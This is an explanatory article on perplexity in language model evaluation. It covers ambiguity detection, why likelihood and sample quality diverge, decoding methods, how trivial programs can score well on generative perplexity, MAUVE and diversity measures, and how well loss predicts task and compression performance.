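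Rewriting the question can help show where the uncertainty comes from. *Aligning Language Models to Explicitly Handle Ambiguity* (2024) has the model clarify the question using its existing knowledge, then compares the entropy of its predictions before and after. It treats a large enough drop as a sign that the question is ambiguous for that model, even if people have labelled it as clear. Other methods, which *Mind the Ambiguity* (2026) reviews, generate several clarified versions and check whether the answers differ. If uncertainty is low for each version but the answers differ, the question was probably unclear. If uncertainty stays high for every version, the model may lack the knowledge to answer, or there may be several valid answers. The extra runs take time, which is a drawback for uses such as answering medical questions.

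*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that adding even a simple signal that a question is ambiguous improved predictions of a model's errors for every model, dataset and uncertainty measure it tested. Some of its methods need training questions that people have labelled as clear or ambiguous, and such labels may not exist for every subject.

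## Creativity and the quality of generated text

A model with low perplexity on existing text can still write badly, partly because its output also depends on how a program picks tokens from its probabilities. Neither low nor high perplexity indicates originality, since repetitive text has low perplexity and random text has high perplexity. Some researchers score a model's writing by the perplexity a second model gives it, but trivial programs can get excellent scores this way. Other methods compare whole collections of generated and human text, measure variety, or have people or other models judge the writing.

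### Predicting well and writing badly

Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015) showed in *A note on the evaluation of generative models* that a model can predict very well and still produce almost nothing but noise. They wrote about image models, but the argument also works for text. Take a good model $p$ and a bad model $q$ that outputs random tokens, and build a mixture that uses $p$ for 1% of texts and $q$ for the other 99%. The mixture gives any text $x$ at least 0.01 times the probability that $p$ gives it, so

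$$-\log\left[0.01\,p(x)+0.99\,q(x)\right]\ \le\ -\log p(x)+\log 100$$

A model can have low perplexity even if most of the text it writes is gibberish. Suppose a mixture draws 1 out of 100 texts from a good language model and fills the other 99 with gibberish. It gives any text at least 1/100 of the probability that the good model gives it, so the text's total surprisal rises by at most $\log 100$, or 4.61 nats, however long the text is. Over 1,000 tokens that is at most 0.0046 nats per token, which raises a perplexity of 10 to at most 10.05.

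The mixture scores almost as well as $p$ because, during scoring, it predicts each token from the real preceding text. Suppose $p$ gives each real token a probability of 0.1, and $q$ gives every token in a vocabulary of 50,000 the same probability. Before the first token, the odds are 99 to 1 that the text will come from $q$. After one real token they are about 50 to 1 in favour of $p$, and after two about 250,000 to 1. From then on the mixture predicts almost exactly as $p$ does. When it generates its own text, however, it usually starts with noise and continues with noise.

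A model can also generate good text and have poor perplexity. If a program stores a million human texts and outputs one at random, its output is as good as human writing, but it gives every new text a probability of zero, so its perplexity on new text is infinite.

In ordinary language models, likelihood and sample quality are more closely related than Theis and colleagues suggest when they call them "largely independent". In *MAUVE*, Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) had people compare text from four sizes of GPT-2. The larger models predicted held-out text better. With one common way of choosing tokens, people also preferred the larger model's text at every step up in size, but with another method they preferred the smallest model's text to that of the next size up.

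### Why the most probable text is bad

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, tested how much the method of choosing tokens affects the generated text. They used GPT-2 Large throughout, so the model's perplexity on held-out text stayed the same. They had the model continue the openings of 5,000 web documents for up to 200 tokens, then measured its perplexity on each set of continuations and how often a continuation ended with a phrase repeated at least three times.

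| Source of the text | Perplexity | Ends in repetition |
|---|---|---|
| People | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Most probable token each time (greedy decoding) | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Sampling from the 40 most probable tokens | 6.88 | 0.78% |
| Nucleus sampling | 13.13 | 0.36% |
| Sampling from all tokens | 22.73 | 0.22% |

Beam search looks for a continuation with a high total probability by extending several candidates at once. In one example about a herd of unicorns, beam search with 16 candidates repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over. GPT-2 gives a phrase a higher probability each time it recurs, so repetition tends to continue once it starts.

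Holtzman and colleagues suggest that human text is less predictable because people avoid stating the obvious. That may be true, but part of the effect occurs with any random source. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the single most probable result of 100 tosses is 100 heads, with a perplexity of 1.67 per toss, but a typical result has about 60 heads and a perplexity of 1.96.

Sampling from all tokens has the opposite problem of producing text that is too unpredictable. If GPT-2's probabilities were exactly right, text sampled from them would be as predictable on average as human text, but the sampled text had nearly twice the perplexity. Holtzman and colleagues attribute this to the tens of thousands of unlikely tokens whose combined probability is too high. If that combined probability is 5% at each step, a 200-token passage will contain about ten of these tokens, and each one makes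 it harder for the text that follows to stay coherent.

Their remedy, nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen total, here 0.95, and samples from that set. If the four most probable tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.06, it keeps only those four. In another context it might keep hundreds. In *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023), Finlayson, Koller and colleagues gave a theoretical reason why such methods work, proving that discarding tokens below some probability threshold can guarantee that every remaining token has a nonzero true probability of coming next.

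Nucleus sampling also exposes a problem with using perplexity to judge a writing system. It gives the tokens it discards a probability of zero, and nearly every long human text contains some of them. A model that uses nucleus sampling therefore has infinite perplexity on such text, as Pimentel, Meister and Cotterell (2022) point out in *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation*. Yet people in the study by Pillutla and colleagues preferred text from the largest GPT-2 when it used nucleus sampling.

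### Perplexity and originality

Text with a very low perplexity is usually made of stock phrases or repetition. But high perplexity is not a reliable sign of originality, because random text also has it. If a program draws tokens at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, no model can achieve an expected perplexity below 50,000 on the result. According to *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), a review of research on variety in model output, researchers use perplexity to detect when creative writing has become too uniform. A low value is a bad sign in that use, although it is usually considered good when measuring fluency.

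Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested the link between perplexity and creativity in *Death of the Novel(ty)*. Twenty-six professional writers read passages of fiction from *The New Yorker* and from language models, and made 8,618 judgements of short expressions. An expression counted as creative if it made sense by itself, fitted its context and seemed original. The researchers computed each expression's perplexity from how often its word sequences occur in trillions of tokens of training text.

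Expressions with higher perplexity were more likely to be rated creative, but among the quarter with the highest perplexity, about 91% of judgements were not "creative". About a quarter of the creative expressions had below-average perplexity. "Even when you're here, you're not here" is made of very common word sequences, yet a writer considered it creative because of what it revealed about the narrator. GPT-5's phrase "in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs" was very unusual but did not fit its passage. Less common expressions were less likely to fit their context in text from the two open models tested, but not in human text.

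### Generative perplexity

Generative perplexity scores text written by a model instead of text written by people. It is the usual metric for diffusion language models, which start from noise or a row of blanks and refine many positions at once. These models can reach the same text through an enormous number of different sequences of refinements. Finding the text's exact probability would mean adding up the probabilities of all those sequences, so researchers generally can't calculate the models' ordinary perplexity.

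They instead have the model write $N$ samples of $n$ tokens and give them to a fixed scorer $R$, typically GPT-2 Large:

$$\text{GenPPL}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{Nn}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\log R\left(x^{(i)}_j\mid x^{(i)}_1,\dots,x^{(i)}_{j-1}\right)\right)$$

*Generalized Discrete Diffusion from Snapshots* (2026), which uses this metric, notes that lower values tend to go with text that people find more fluent. But Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, explain why the lowest value does not belong to the best model. Ordinary expected loss is the entropy of human text, which is the same for every model, plus a divergence. If $G$ is the distribution of the generated texts, the expected loss behind generative perplexity is

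$$\frac{1}{n}\left[H(G)+D(G\,\|\,R)\right]$$

When GPT-2 scores the text that another model generates, the score depends partly on that model's entropy, so the model can improve its score by writing less varied text. A program that always outputs the one text to which GPT-2 assigns the highest probability would get the best possible score, better than a perfect copy of GPT-2.

Researchers usually guard against this by also reporting unigram entropy, which measures how evenly each sample uses different tokens and is low for a text that repeats one word. *Generative Frontiers* (2026) credits this check with avoiding extreme failures. However, unigram entropy ignores token order and can't detect a program that writes the same text every time.

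### Trivial programs with excellent scores

To demonstrate these gaps, Franca and Tong built four programs that involve no training and write nonsense:

- Periodic-400 lists the 400 most common tokens in order of frequency and then starts the list again. It produces the same text every time.
- Mirror draws the first half of a text at random from the 5,000 most common tokens, then copies it to make the second half.
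- Phrase bank strings together random five-token phrases from the 5,000 most common ones.
- Top-64 draws every token at random from the 64 most common.

They compared these programs with published models trained on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. MAUVE scores, explained below, range from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Source | Generative perplexity | Unigram entropy | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|
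| Real web text | 17.1 | 5.48 | 1.000 |
| CoBit-M (diffusion) | 19.3 | 5.39 | 0.307 |
| Periodic-400 | 19.6 | 5.93 | 0.004 |
| Plaid (diffusion) | 20.7 | 5.32 | 0.896 |
| Mirror | 40.8 | 5.20 | 0.006 |
| Phrase bank | 60.7 | 4.63 | 0.010 |
| Top-64 | 99.9 | 3.78 | 0.004 |
| MDLM (diffusion) | 110.5 | 5.64 | 0.827 |

Periodic-400, which repeats a list of 400 tokens to fill a 1,024-token text, had a better generative perplexity than all but one of the trained models and the highest entropy of all. The first 400 tokens are hard to predict, but GPT-2 predicts the repetitions well. Lists of other lengths had perplexities between 4.73 and 7.14, far below that of real text, with entropy in the normal range. On a second collection of shorter texts, a list of 64 tokens had a perplexity of 29.4, compared with 56.9 for real text.

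The problem also affects comparisons of real models. Of the trained models, CoBit-M had the best generative perplexity but ranked last on six measures of how closely the models' texts resembled real ones. Giving CoBit-M more refinement steps lowered its generative perplexity below that of real text, but also made its samples more similar to one another.

Aiming for the perplexity of human text instead of the lowest value would not solve this. Pillutla and colleagues built a program that starts each text with random tokens and picks the rest to bring the running perplexity close to that of human text. Its output matched human text almost exactly on perplexity but scored only 0.06 on MAUVE.

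The ranking of models can also depend on which model scores their text. In *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-2 on Wikipedia and scored their output with the original versions. The small scorer gave the best score to the small fine-tuned model, and the medium scorer gave it to the medium one. OPT-2.7B, a scorer from a different family, ranked the largest model first.

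Franca and Tong recommend reporting quality ratings from a language model together with two kinds of entropy and several comparisons with real text. The second kind of entropy measures how much the token at each position varies between samples, and it is zero for Periodic-400. Dividing generative perplexity by the exponential of this entropy removes the reward for writing the same text every time, but Mirror then scores better than every trained diffusion model in the comparison. Generative perplexity remains in use. In November 2026, *Learning from Context* reported it alongside token entropy and MAUVE.

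### Comparing collections of text

MAUVE compares a set of generated texts with a set of human ones. It accounts both for text that people would not write and for kinds of human text that the model never produces. Pillutla and colleagues compute it in four steps:

1. Collect human texts and generated texts, 5,000 generated ones in their experiments.
2. Use a language model, by default GPT-2 Large, to convert each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its features.
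3. Group all the embeddings into clusters, 500 by default, and find the share of human texts, $P$, and of generated texts, $Q$, in each cluster.
4. Mix the two sets of shares, $R_\lambda=\lambda P+(1-\lambda)Q$, and compute the divergences $D(Q\,\|\,R_\lambda)$ and $D(P\,\|\,R_\lambda)$ for many values of $\lambda$. MAUVE is the area under the curve formed by $e^{-c\,D}$ for the two divergences, where $c$ is a scaling constant.

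MAUVE groups human and generated text into clusters and measures how far each set's distribution over the clusters diverges from a mixture of the two. Using the mixture keeps the divergences finite even when one set has no text in a cluster. For the largest GPT-2 model, MAUVE was 0.02 with greedy decoding, 0.88 with sampling from all tokens and 0.94 with nucleus sampling. Across eight combinations of model and sampling method, MAUVE had a rank correlation of 0.95 with human ratings of how human-like the text was, compared with 0.81 for the gap in perplexity between generated and human text. The correlations with ratings of how interesting the text was were lower, at 0.81 for MAUVE and 0.64 for the perplexity gap.

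However, MAUVE's score depends on which model produces the embeddings. Tianxing He and colleagues replaced ten tokens in each text with random ones. With GPT-2 embeddings, MAUVE fell by 1.3% when the errors were at the start and by 99.4% when they were at the end. With RoBERTa embeddings, it fell by about 90% or more wherever the errors were. Pimentel and colleagues found that even removing every "a" and "the" hardly affected the clusters into which MAUVE groups the embeddings. They attribute MAUVE's success to this clustering, because simpler divergences worked at least as well on the same clusters.

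Franca and Tong avoid embeddings by using compression. They fit one compressor to human text and another to generated text, then measure how many extra bits per byte each needs for new text of the other kind. For the diffusion model ELF-M, the compressor fitted to human text needed only 0.05 extra bits per byte for generated text, while the one fitted to generated text needed 0.18 for human text. ELF-M's output was therefore realistic but less varied than human writing. These compressors use at most the previous two and a half bytes as context, so they can't measure whether a paragraph makes sense as a whole.

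These comparisons do not measure originality. Web pages from the training collection scored a perfect 1.000 on MAUVE, so a program that copied such pages at random would get the same score.

### How alike models' creative work is

Self-BLEU is a simple measure of variety that counts the word sequences each generated text shares with the others. Newer studies compare embeddings, so two texts that express the same idea in different words count as similar. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) used this method to compare answers to 100 open-ended requests, each given to every model 50 times. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to a request was above 0.8, where 1 means identical. Answers from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, most of the 25 models in one comparison tended to call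 it a river.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) measured the similarity of answers that responded to the same request but expressed different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of those pairs also scored above 0.8, because both answers were about the same thing in a similar style. The original study's pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so shared subject and style don't explain all of the similarity. A further test with 15 newer models confirmed that rivers dominate metaphors for time, appearing in 80.5% of 750 responses, but time was among the least varied of the 12 topics tested.

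Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026) compared short stories by people and language models in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* They took 44 prompts from a Reddit writing forum, each with stories by different people, and had ten models write stories for the same prompts. An automatic method decided which of two stories had a plot closer to that of a third. When the third story was by a person, the method chose another person's story over a model's only 30.8% of the time. When it was by a model, the method chose another story by the same model over the alternative 80–90% of the time for most models. Human annotators agreed with the method on 82% of a sample. Raising the randomness of sampling or telling models what to avoid made little difference. Schaeffer and colleagues, in contrast, found that prompting reliably increased the variety of embeddings. But the two studies measured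 different things, and a story can change its wording and setting while keeping its plot.

Models may also be growing more alike. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. When models from different companies were asked for unusual uses of everyday objects, the average distance between their answers fell from about 0.50 in the earliest group to below 0.40 in the latest. On the requests from *Artificial Hivemind*, the distance fell only from about 0.34 to 0.32. The study used one answer per model and did not control for length, so a shared format could explain part of the trend.

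Variety is also no guarantee of quality. Random strings of words are more varied than any novel.

### Human and model judges

People can judge whether a text is coherent or interesting, but they usually read only one or two texts at a time. Franca and Tong prove that no method that scores each text separately can penalize a lack of variety. The average score of a set of texts is never higher than the score of its best text, so a program can do at least as well by repeating that text. Language models used as judges have the same weakness. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra ranked CoBit-M third among the generators, although CoBit-M's samples were the most repetitive of any trained model's. However, three of the four model judges ranked all four nonsense programs below every trained model. The fourth, MiniMax-M3, often declared a tie because both texts were poor.

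Nine people also compared 35-word extracts from the trained models and from real web pages. Their ranking of the models had a correlation of 0.67 with Nemotron's. They rated Plaid and ELF-M above real text, but 300 comparisons of such short extracts are weak evidence that either model can write a good page.

Holtzman and colleagues used a score called HUSE, which combines human judgement with model probability. It tests whether a classifier can tell human from generated text using only people's ratings of how typical each text is and the probability the model assigns to it. Nucleus sampling scored best, at 0.97, while sampling from the 40 most probable tokens scored 0.19. Each method needed 4,000 ratings. The researchers also had to mix some of the original probabilities back in because truncation had set so many to zero.

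Jiang and colleagues had 25 people judge each of many answers to open-ended requests. Language models' ratings matched people's less well when the answers were of similar overall quality but people disagreed about which they liked. A single quality score therefore works worst for writing that some readers love and others dislike.

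## Whether lower perplexity means better performance on tasks

Models with lower perplexity usually do better at tasks such as answering questions and writing code. Among models trained on the same data, perplexity often predicts average scores across tasks. But models with almost equal perplexity can differ in ability, and performance on many individual tasks does not improve predictably as perplexity falls. Compressing a model can also change its answers while barely changing its perplexity.

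People who say that perplexity "predicts performance" may mean any of three claims:

- **Correlation:** across many different models, those with lower loss tend to score higher.
- **Prediction:** among models trained on the same data in a similar way, loss is enough to predict a task score.
- **Determination:** two models with equal loss always have equal abilities.

There is good evidence for correlation. Prediction works for averages over many tasks and for some single tasks, but determination is false.

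### Speech recognition in the 1990s

Researchers first compared perplexity with task performance in speech recognition. A recognizer combines an acoustic model, which estimates how well each candidate word fits the sound, with a language model, which estimates how likely the word is in context. The usual score is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words the speaker said.

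Improving only the language model could reduce speech recognition errors. Language Log's *High-entropy speech recognition, automatic and otherwise* describes an experiment by Lee and Chen that kept the acoustic models and test material the same. With a language model that looked at one previous word, perplexity was 110 and the word error rate was 7.4%. With one that looked at two previous words, perplexity fell to 58 and the error rate to 5.1%.

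Perplexity was a poor guide to which kinds of speech were hard to recognize, however. ISIP's *Performance vs. Perplexity*, from a speech research group, lists typical results of the time:

| Speech | Vocabulary | Perplexity | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air travel queries | 1,800 | 12 | 4% |
| Resource Management | 1,000 | 60 | 4% |
| *Wall Street Journal* | 20,000 | 200–250 | 15% |
| Conversation | over 50,000 | 100–150 | 30% |

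Conversation had about half the perplexity of the newspaper text but twice the error rate. ISIP also gives a formula that William Fisher of the US standards institute NIST proposed in 2000, in which the error rate in percent is about $-12.37+6.48\log_2(\text{perplexity})$. The formula gives 33% for a perplexity of 125, close to the figure for conversation, but 26% for Resource Management, more than six times the actual rate. According to ISIP, speech recognition is often difficult mainly because the likely words sound alike, which perplexity does not measure.

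The link was also unreliable for more complicated language models. In 1999, Clarkson and Robinson wrote in *Towards Improved Language Model Evaluation Measures* that it was weaker than people had once thought. The same year, Ito, Kohda and Ostendorf wrote in *A New Metric for Stochastic Language Model Evaluation* that perplexity tracked errors well for simple models based on short word sequences, but that other researchers had reported a poor correlation for more complicated models. Ito's team proposed a metric that compares the score of the correct word with that of the model's most likely word in the same place, and it correlated more strongly with word accuracy than perplexity did.

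Suppose a speaker says "ship", and the sound fits "chip" equally well. Two language models both give "ship" a probability of 0.2, so they have the same surprisal on the correct word. One gives "chip" 0.1 and the other gives it 0.3, so only the first leads the recognizer to the right word. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the correct text, but a recognizer has to choose between that text and similar-sounding alternatives. *Acoustic Sensitive Language Model Perplexity for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2006) gives this as the main reason for the poor correlation between perplexity and recognition accuracy.

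### Compression and benchmark scores

*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* provides the best-known evidence for a correlation between loss and task performance among large language models. It compared 31 public models from different organizations on 12 benchmarks. The researchers measured loss in bits per character on recently published text, which the models were unlikely to have trained on, and gave every model 1,900 tokens of context. They matched the text to the ability being tested, using web pages for knowledge and common sense, Python code for programming, and mathematics papers for mathematical reasoning.

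The correlation between average loss and average benchmark score was −0.93, and it was about −0.95 within each of the three areas. Scores on most individual benchmarks also had a nearly linear relationship with loss. The correlation was −0.95 for TriviaQA and −0.89 for MMLU, a set of exam questions on many subjects. Measuring loss on textbooks instead of web pages strengthened the MMLU correlation to −0.93.

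The correlation was much weaker when the text did not match the task, such as when the researchers used web pages to predict mathematics scores, or code to predict knowledge scores. When models solved mathematics problems by writing programs, a mixture of code and mathematics papers predicted their scores better than either alone. A few million characters of text were enough for a stable result.

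Despite the correlation of −0.93, average scores typically differed from the fitted line by about 3 percentage points, so loss could not reliably rank two models with predicted scores of 50% and 52%. The models also ranged from about 7 billion to 72 billion parameters, and a high correlation is easier to get when models vary widely in ability.

Some models scored higher on benchmarks than expected from their loss. The researchers left three Qwen models out of the mathematics analysis because a separate test suggested that they had trained on benchmark questions. The Deepseek-coder models also scored higher than expected on programming, perhaps because they trained on private data that resembled the tests, but the researchers could not check this. Training on material similar to a benchmark can raise a model's score without improving its predictions of ordinary text as much.

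The study included only base models and tasks with prompts of under 2,048 tokens. The link is weaker on long documents.

### Models of different sizes with the same loss

Perplexity predicts task scores more accurately when the models share their training data. In *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022) studied Meta's OPT models, which range from 125 million to 175 billion parameters and share a tokenizer and training data. They tested checkpoints (copies saved during training) on 74 multiple-choice tasks, with two worked examples in each prompt. When they plotted average accuracy against perplexity, the curves for the different sizes largely overlapped. A small model trained for longer did about as well as a large model with the same perplexity.

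Perplexity was a better predictor than model size or training computation. Smaller models did better than larger ones trained with equal computation, except for the very smallest, but larger models did better when all were trained on the same number of tokens. Perplexity reflected the effects of both size and training.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found the same pattern with models they trained themselves. They used one mixture of English and Chinese text for models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, and tested copies of each on 12 sets of tasks. Again, models of different sizes followed the same curve. These are some of the correlations between training loss and score:

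| Task | Correlation |
|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | −0.99 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | −0.99 |
| WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) | −0.99 |
| MMLU (exams) | −0.90 |
| GSM8K (mathematical word problems) | −0.87 |

The correlations are weaker for MMLU and GSM8K because, on these tasks and their Chinese counterparts, all three models did no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, a perplexity of 9, and only then began to improve. Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models on up to 500 billion tokens each. These models stayed near chance on the same four tasks while improving on the others.

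A developer with only those smaller models could not have predicted the later improvement from their flat scores. The threshold of 2.2 applies only to this tokenizer and mixture of text. Xia and colleagues saw sharp improvements on some tasks below a perplexity of 8, but the two figures are not comparable.

### Why the training data matters

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, tested which features of training change the relationship between loss and task performance. They used more than 6,000 saved copies of models, and measured performance by the loss on the correct answers to test questions. The relationship followed a curve of the form

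$$L_{\text{task}}\approx K\,(L_{\text{text}}-E_{\text{text}})^{\kappa}+E_{\text{task}}$$

where $L_{\text{text}}$ is the loss on general text, $E_{\text{text}}$ and $E_{\text{task}}$ are the lowest losses that models trained on that data can reach, and $K$ and $\kappa$ are fitted constants.

Changing the training data shifted the curve substantially. Changing the model's size, context length or optimizer settings had little or no effect, and changing the tokenizer usually had a small effect. Even replacing the Transformer with Mamba, a very different kind of network, made little difference. Two models with equal loss on general text should therefore perform similarly if they trained on the same data, but not necessarily if they trained on different data.

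Two models with the same perplexity can differ on a task if they were trained on different data. Suppose 1% of the tokens in a test text belong to arithmetic. Model A has a loss of 2.00 nats on every kind of token. Model B was trained on more arithmetic, and has a loss of 2.015 on ordinary tokens and 0.515 on arithmetic. Both have an average loss of 2.00, and so the same perplexity, but a typical correct arithmetic token has a probability of about 0.14 under model A and 0.60 under model B. Models trained on the same data tend to learn the same things in a similar order, so their losses are less likely to differ in this way.

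Changing the text used to measure loss can reverse a comparison between models. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed models trained on one of two collections of web text, C4 or RedPajama. When they measured loss on C4, the RedPajama models did better than C4 models with the same loss on CoQA, a test of questions asked in conversation. When they measured loss on computer code, the C4 models did better.

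Some researchers now rely on the link between perplexity and task performance as long as the training data stays the same. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) call this link the "perplexity-capability correspondence" and assume it holds when they compare network designs by loss. They say that research on the choice of training data probably needs other methods. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) offers some support for relying on the link more widely. It compared several strategies for getting more training out of limited data, and the task results from all of them fell on a single curve when plotted against loss.

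### Equal loss with unequal ability

Networks with the same design, training data and loss can still differ in ability. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, using text from an artificial grammar so that they could calculate its entropy, and therefore the lowest possible loss, exactly. They trained networks to fill in masked words until the loss was close to that minimum. They then tested what each network had learned by training a simple classifier to identify hidden parts of a sentence's structure from the network's internal state.

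They compared a normally trained network with one also trained to make its internal state less useful for such tasks without raising its loss. They also included a "lookup table", an imaginary model that represents each sentence only by the exactly correct probabilities for the missing words.

| Model | Loss | Accuracy, task A | Accuracy, task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
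| Training with the harmful goal | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The lookup table had the best possible loss and the worst accuracy on both tasks. Liu and colleagues also found that larger networks did better than smaller ones with almost the same loss, and that accuracy could keep rising after loss had stopped falling.

Their explanation is that training tends towards "flat" solutions, in which small changes to the parameters hardly affect the loss. They prove that the random noise in ordinary training pushes a network towards such solutions once it reaches the minimum loss. Flatter networks also did better in their tests. On a third task, the normally trained network was more than twice as flat as the one with the harmful goal, and its accuracy was 55.7%, compared with 50.2% for the other.

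These results have limited bearing on how well a language model answers questions. The networks filled in masked words instead of predicting the next one, and the tests measured what a classifier could extract from the networks rather than their own output. Two models that both match the true probabilities of a source must give the same predictions for any text from that source. The experiment therefore shows that equal loss does not mean equal usefulness for further training.

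Du and colleagues add that large language models are far from their minimum loss, and that their own tests used prompts and no further training. But models far from the minimum can still make different predictions with the same average loss, as models A and B do. Models with equal loss can also differ in accuracy, because confidence affects loss, as Veličković and colleagues showed. Reinforcement learning can raise task scores without lowering loss on ordinary text.

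### How often task scores are predictable

Averages over dozens of tasks can hide tasks that do not follow the trend. Lourie, Hu and Cho examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and asked whether scores followed a simple formula often used to extrapolate from small models to large ones:

$$y=a\,e^{cL}+b$$

Here $y$ is the task score, $L$ is the loss, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are fitted constants. Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably. On the others, as loss fell, scores got worse, rose and then fell, varied too much, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then jumped.

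The figure of 39% probably understates how much performance depends on loss. If every model improves suddenly on a task at the same loss, the task counts as unpredictable because the jump couldn't be extrapolated from weaker models, but its scores still depend closely on loss. Testing models that are too similar can also hide a trend. Lourie and colleagues found no trend on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, in one group of models, but a clearer one in a group with a wider range of losses. On CommonsenseQA, scores rose and fell in one study but improved steadily in another, which used a different number of answer choices.

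Poorly tuned small models may add to the problem. In the 2026 study, Lourie and colleagues trained models with 4 million or more parameters, varying settings such as the learning rate. They could fit an accurate relationship between size and loss when they tried 256 combinations of settings for each size, but could not see a reliable one with 4 or 16. Errors from poor tuning carry over into forecasts of task scores based on those models.

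*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a neural network to predict a model's future accuracy from its past accuracy and its losses on individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, the average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard formula based on loss. This suggests that averaging the loss discards information about particular abilities.

The link between perplexity and task performance can be even weaker in specialized uses. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) found that larger models and more data reliably lowered loss on chemical data, but results varied widely between tasks. It recommends testing models regularly on a small sample of the intended task.

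The link is also weak when the models differ only slightly. *Every Part Has Its Role* (2026) compared many ways of augmenting a training text by part of speech, such as nouns or verbs. The correlation between the improvement in perplexity and the gain in accuracy was 0.38 for one method and 0.30 for another, and the 0.30 could be due to chance. Some versions improved on the tasks with little or no improvement in perplexity, and others did the opposite. Developers often have to choose between versions this similar, so a strong correlation across very different models may not help them.

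### Compressed models

Developers compress models to make them cheaper to run. Quantization stores the parameters with fewer bits, and pruning removes some of the parameters. Developers often use perplexity to check whether compression has damaged a model, because it requires no labelled questions. Perplexity can show that a model has become unusable, but it often doesn't reveal smaller losses of ability.

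*Compressing LLMs* (2023) found that perplexity did not change significantly until compression reached about 45–60%, although the models' abilities had already changed. In one example, the chatbot Vicuna-7B answered a question correctly before compression but gave false or irrelevant answers after it was pruned by half or quantized to 4 bits.

Accuracy can hide changes too. Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly. After compression, it gets 50 of those wrong but 50 of the others right. Its accuracy is still 70%, but one answer in ten has changed from right to wrong or the reverse. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) call these changes "flips" and report them across several compression methods. Their compressed models were also significantly worse at writing free-form answers, even when accuracy was similar.

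Flips can occur even when compression has not damaged a model. If two options have almost equal probabilities, a tiny numerical difference can change which one comes first. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026) notes that even mathematically lossless software changes can alter a model's output through rounding. To judge compression by flips, a researcher needs to know how many occur without it. Another measure is the divergence between the original and compressed models' probabilities, which shows how much the predictions have changed at each token, whether or not they have improved.

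More recent studies have found that similar changes in perplexity can accompany very different losses of ability. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) tested whether small models could still define rare words after severe quantization. Perplexity rose by 44.7% for Qwen2.5-7B and by almost the same percentage for Granite-4.0-H-1B, but Granite lost 43.6% of its definitions, about twelve times the share that Qwen lost.

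*Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026) compressed models for financial work. Perplexity on Wikipedia text correctly ranked the compression methods by how much they harmed classification, but not by how much they harmed answers to numerical questions. Quantizing with GPTQ gave better perplexity than quantizing with AWQ, but worse results on the numerical questions. Models pruned with Wanda kept much of their ability to classify text but lost most of their numerical ability, a difference that a single perplexity figure cannot show.

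How well perplexity predicts accuracy also depends on the benchmark. In *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics* (2026), the correlation between perplexity and accuracy under compression ranged from 0.77 on HellaSwag to 0.20 on BoolQ. Perplexity can get worse without changing the model's answer if compression makes every option less probable by the same factor. The answer can also change with almost no effect on perplexity if compression slightly lowers the probability of the correct option alone.

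### Abrupt scores from smooth loss

A task score can jump while loss falls smoothly, because many tasks accept an answer only if all of it is right. If a model gives each correct token a probability $p$, given that the earlier ones were correct, the chance that it samples an entire answer of $n$ tokens correctly is

$$p^n=e^{-nL}$$

where $L$ is the loss on the answer. For a 10-token answer, raising $p$ from 0.80 to 0.95 raises the chance of a correct answer from 11% to 60%:

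| Probability of each correct token | Loss in nats | Perplexity on the answer | 10-token answer correct | 50-token answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 1.25 | 11% | 0.001% |
| 0.85 | 0.16 | 1.18 | 20% | 0.03% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 1.11 | 35% | 0.5% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.05 | 60% | 8% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.01 | 90% | 61% |

The score for 50-token answers stays close to zero for most of the table and then rises steeply. If the test gave credit for each correct token instead, the score would rise steadily from 80% to 99%.

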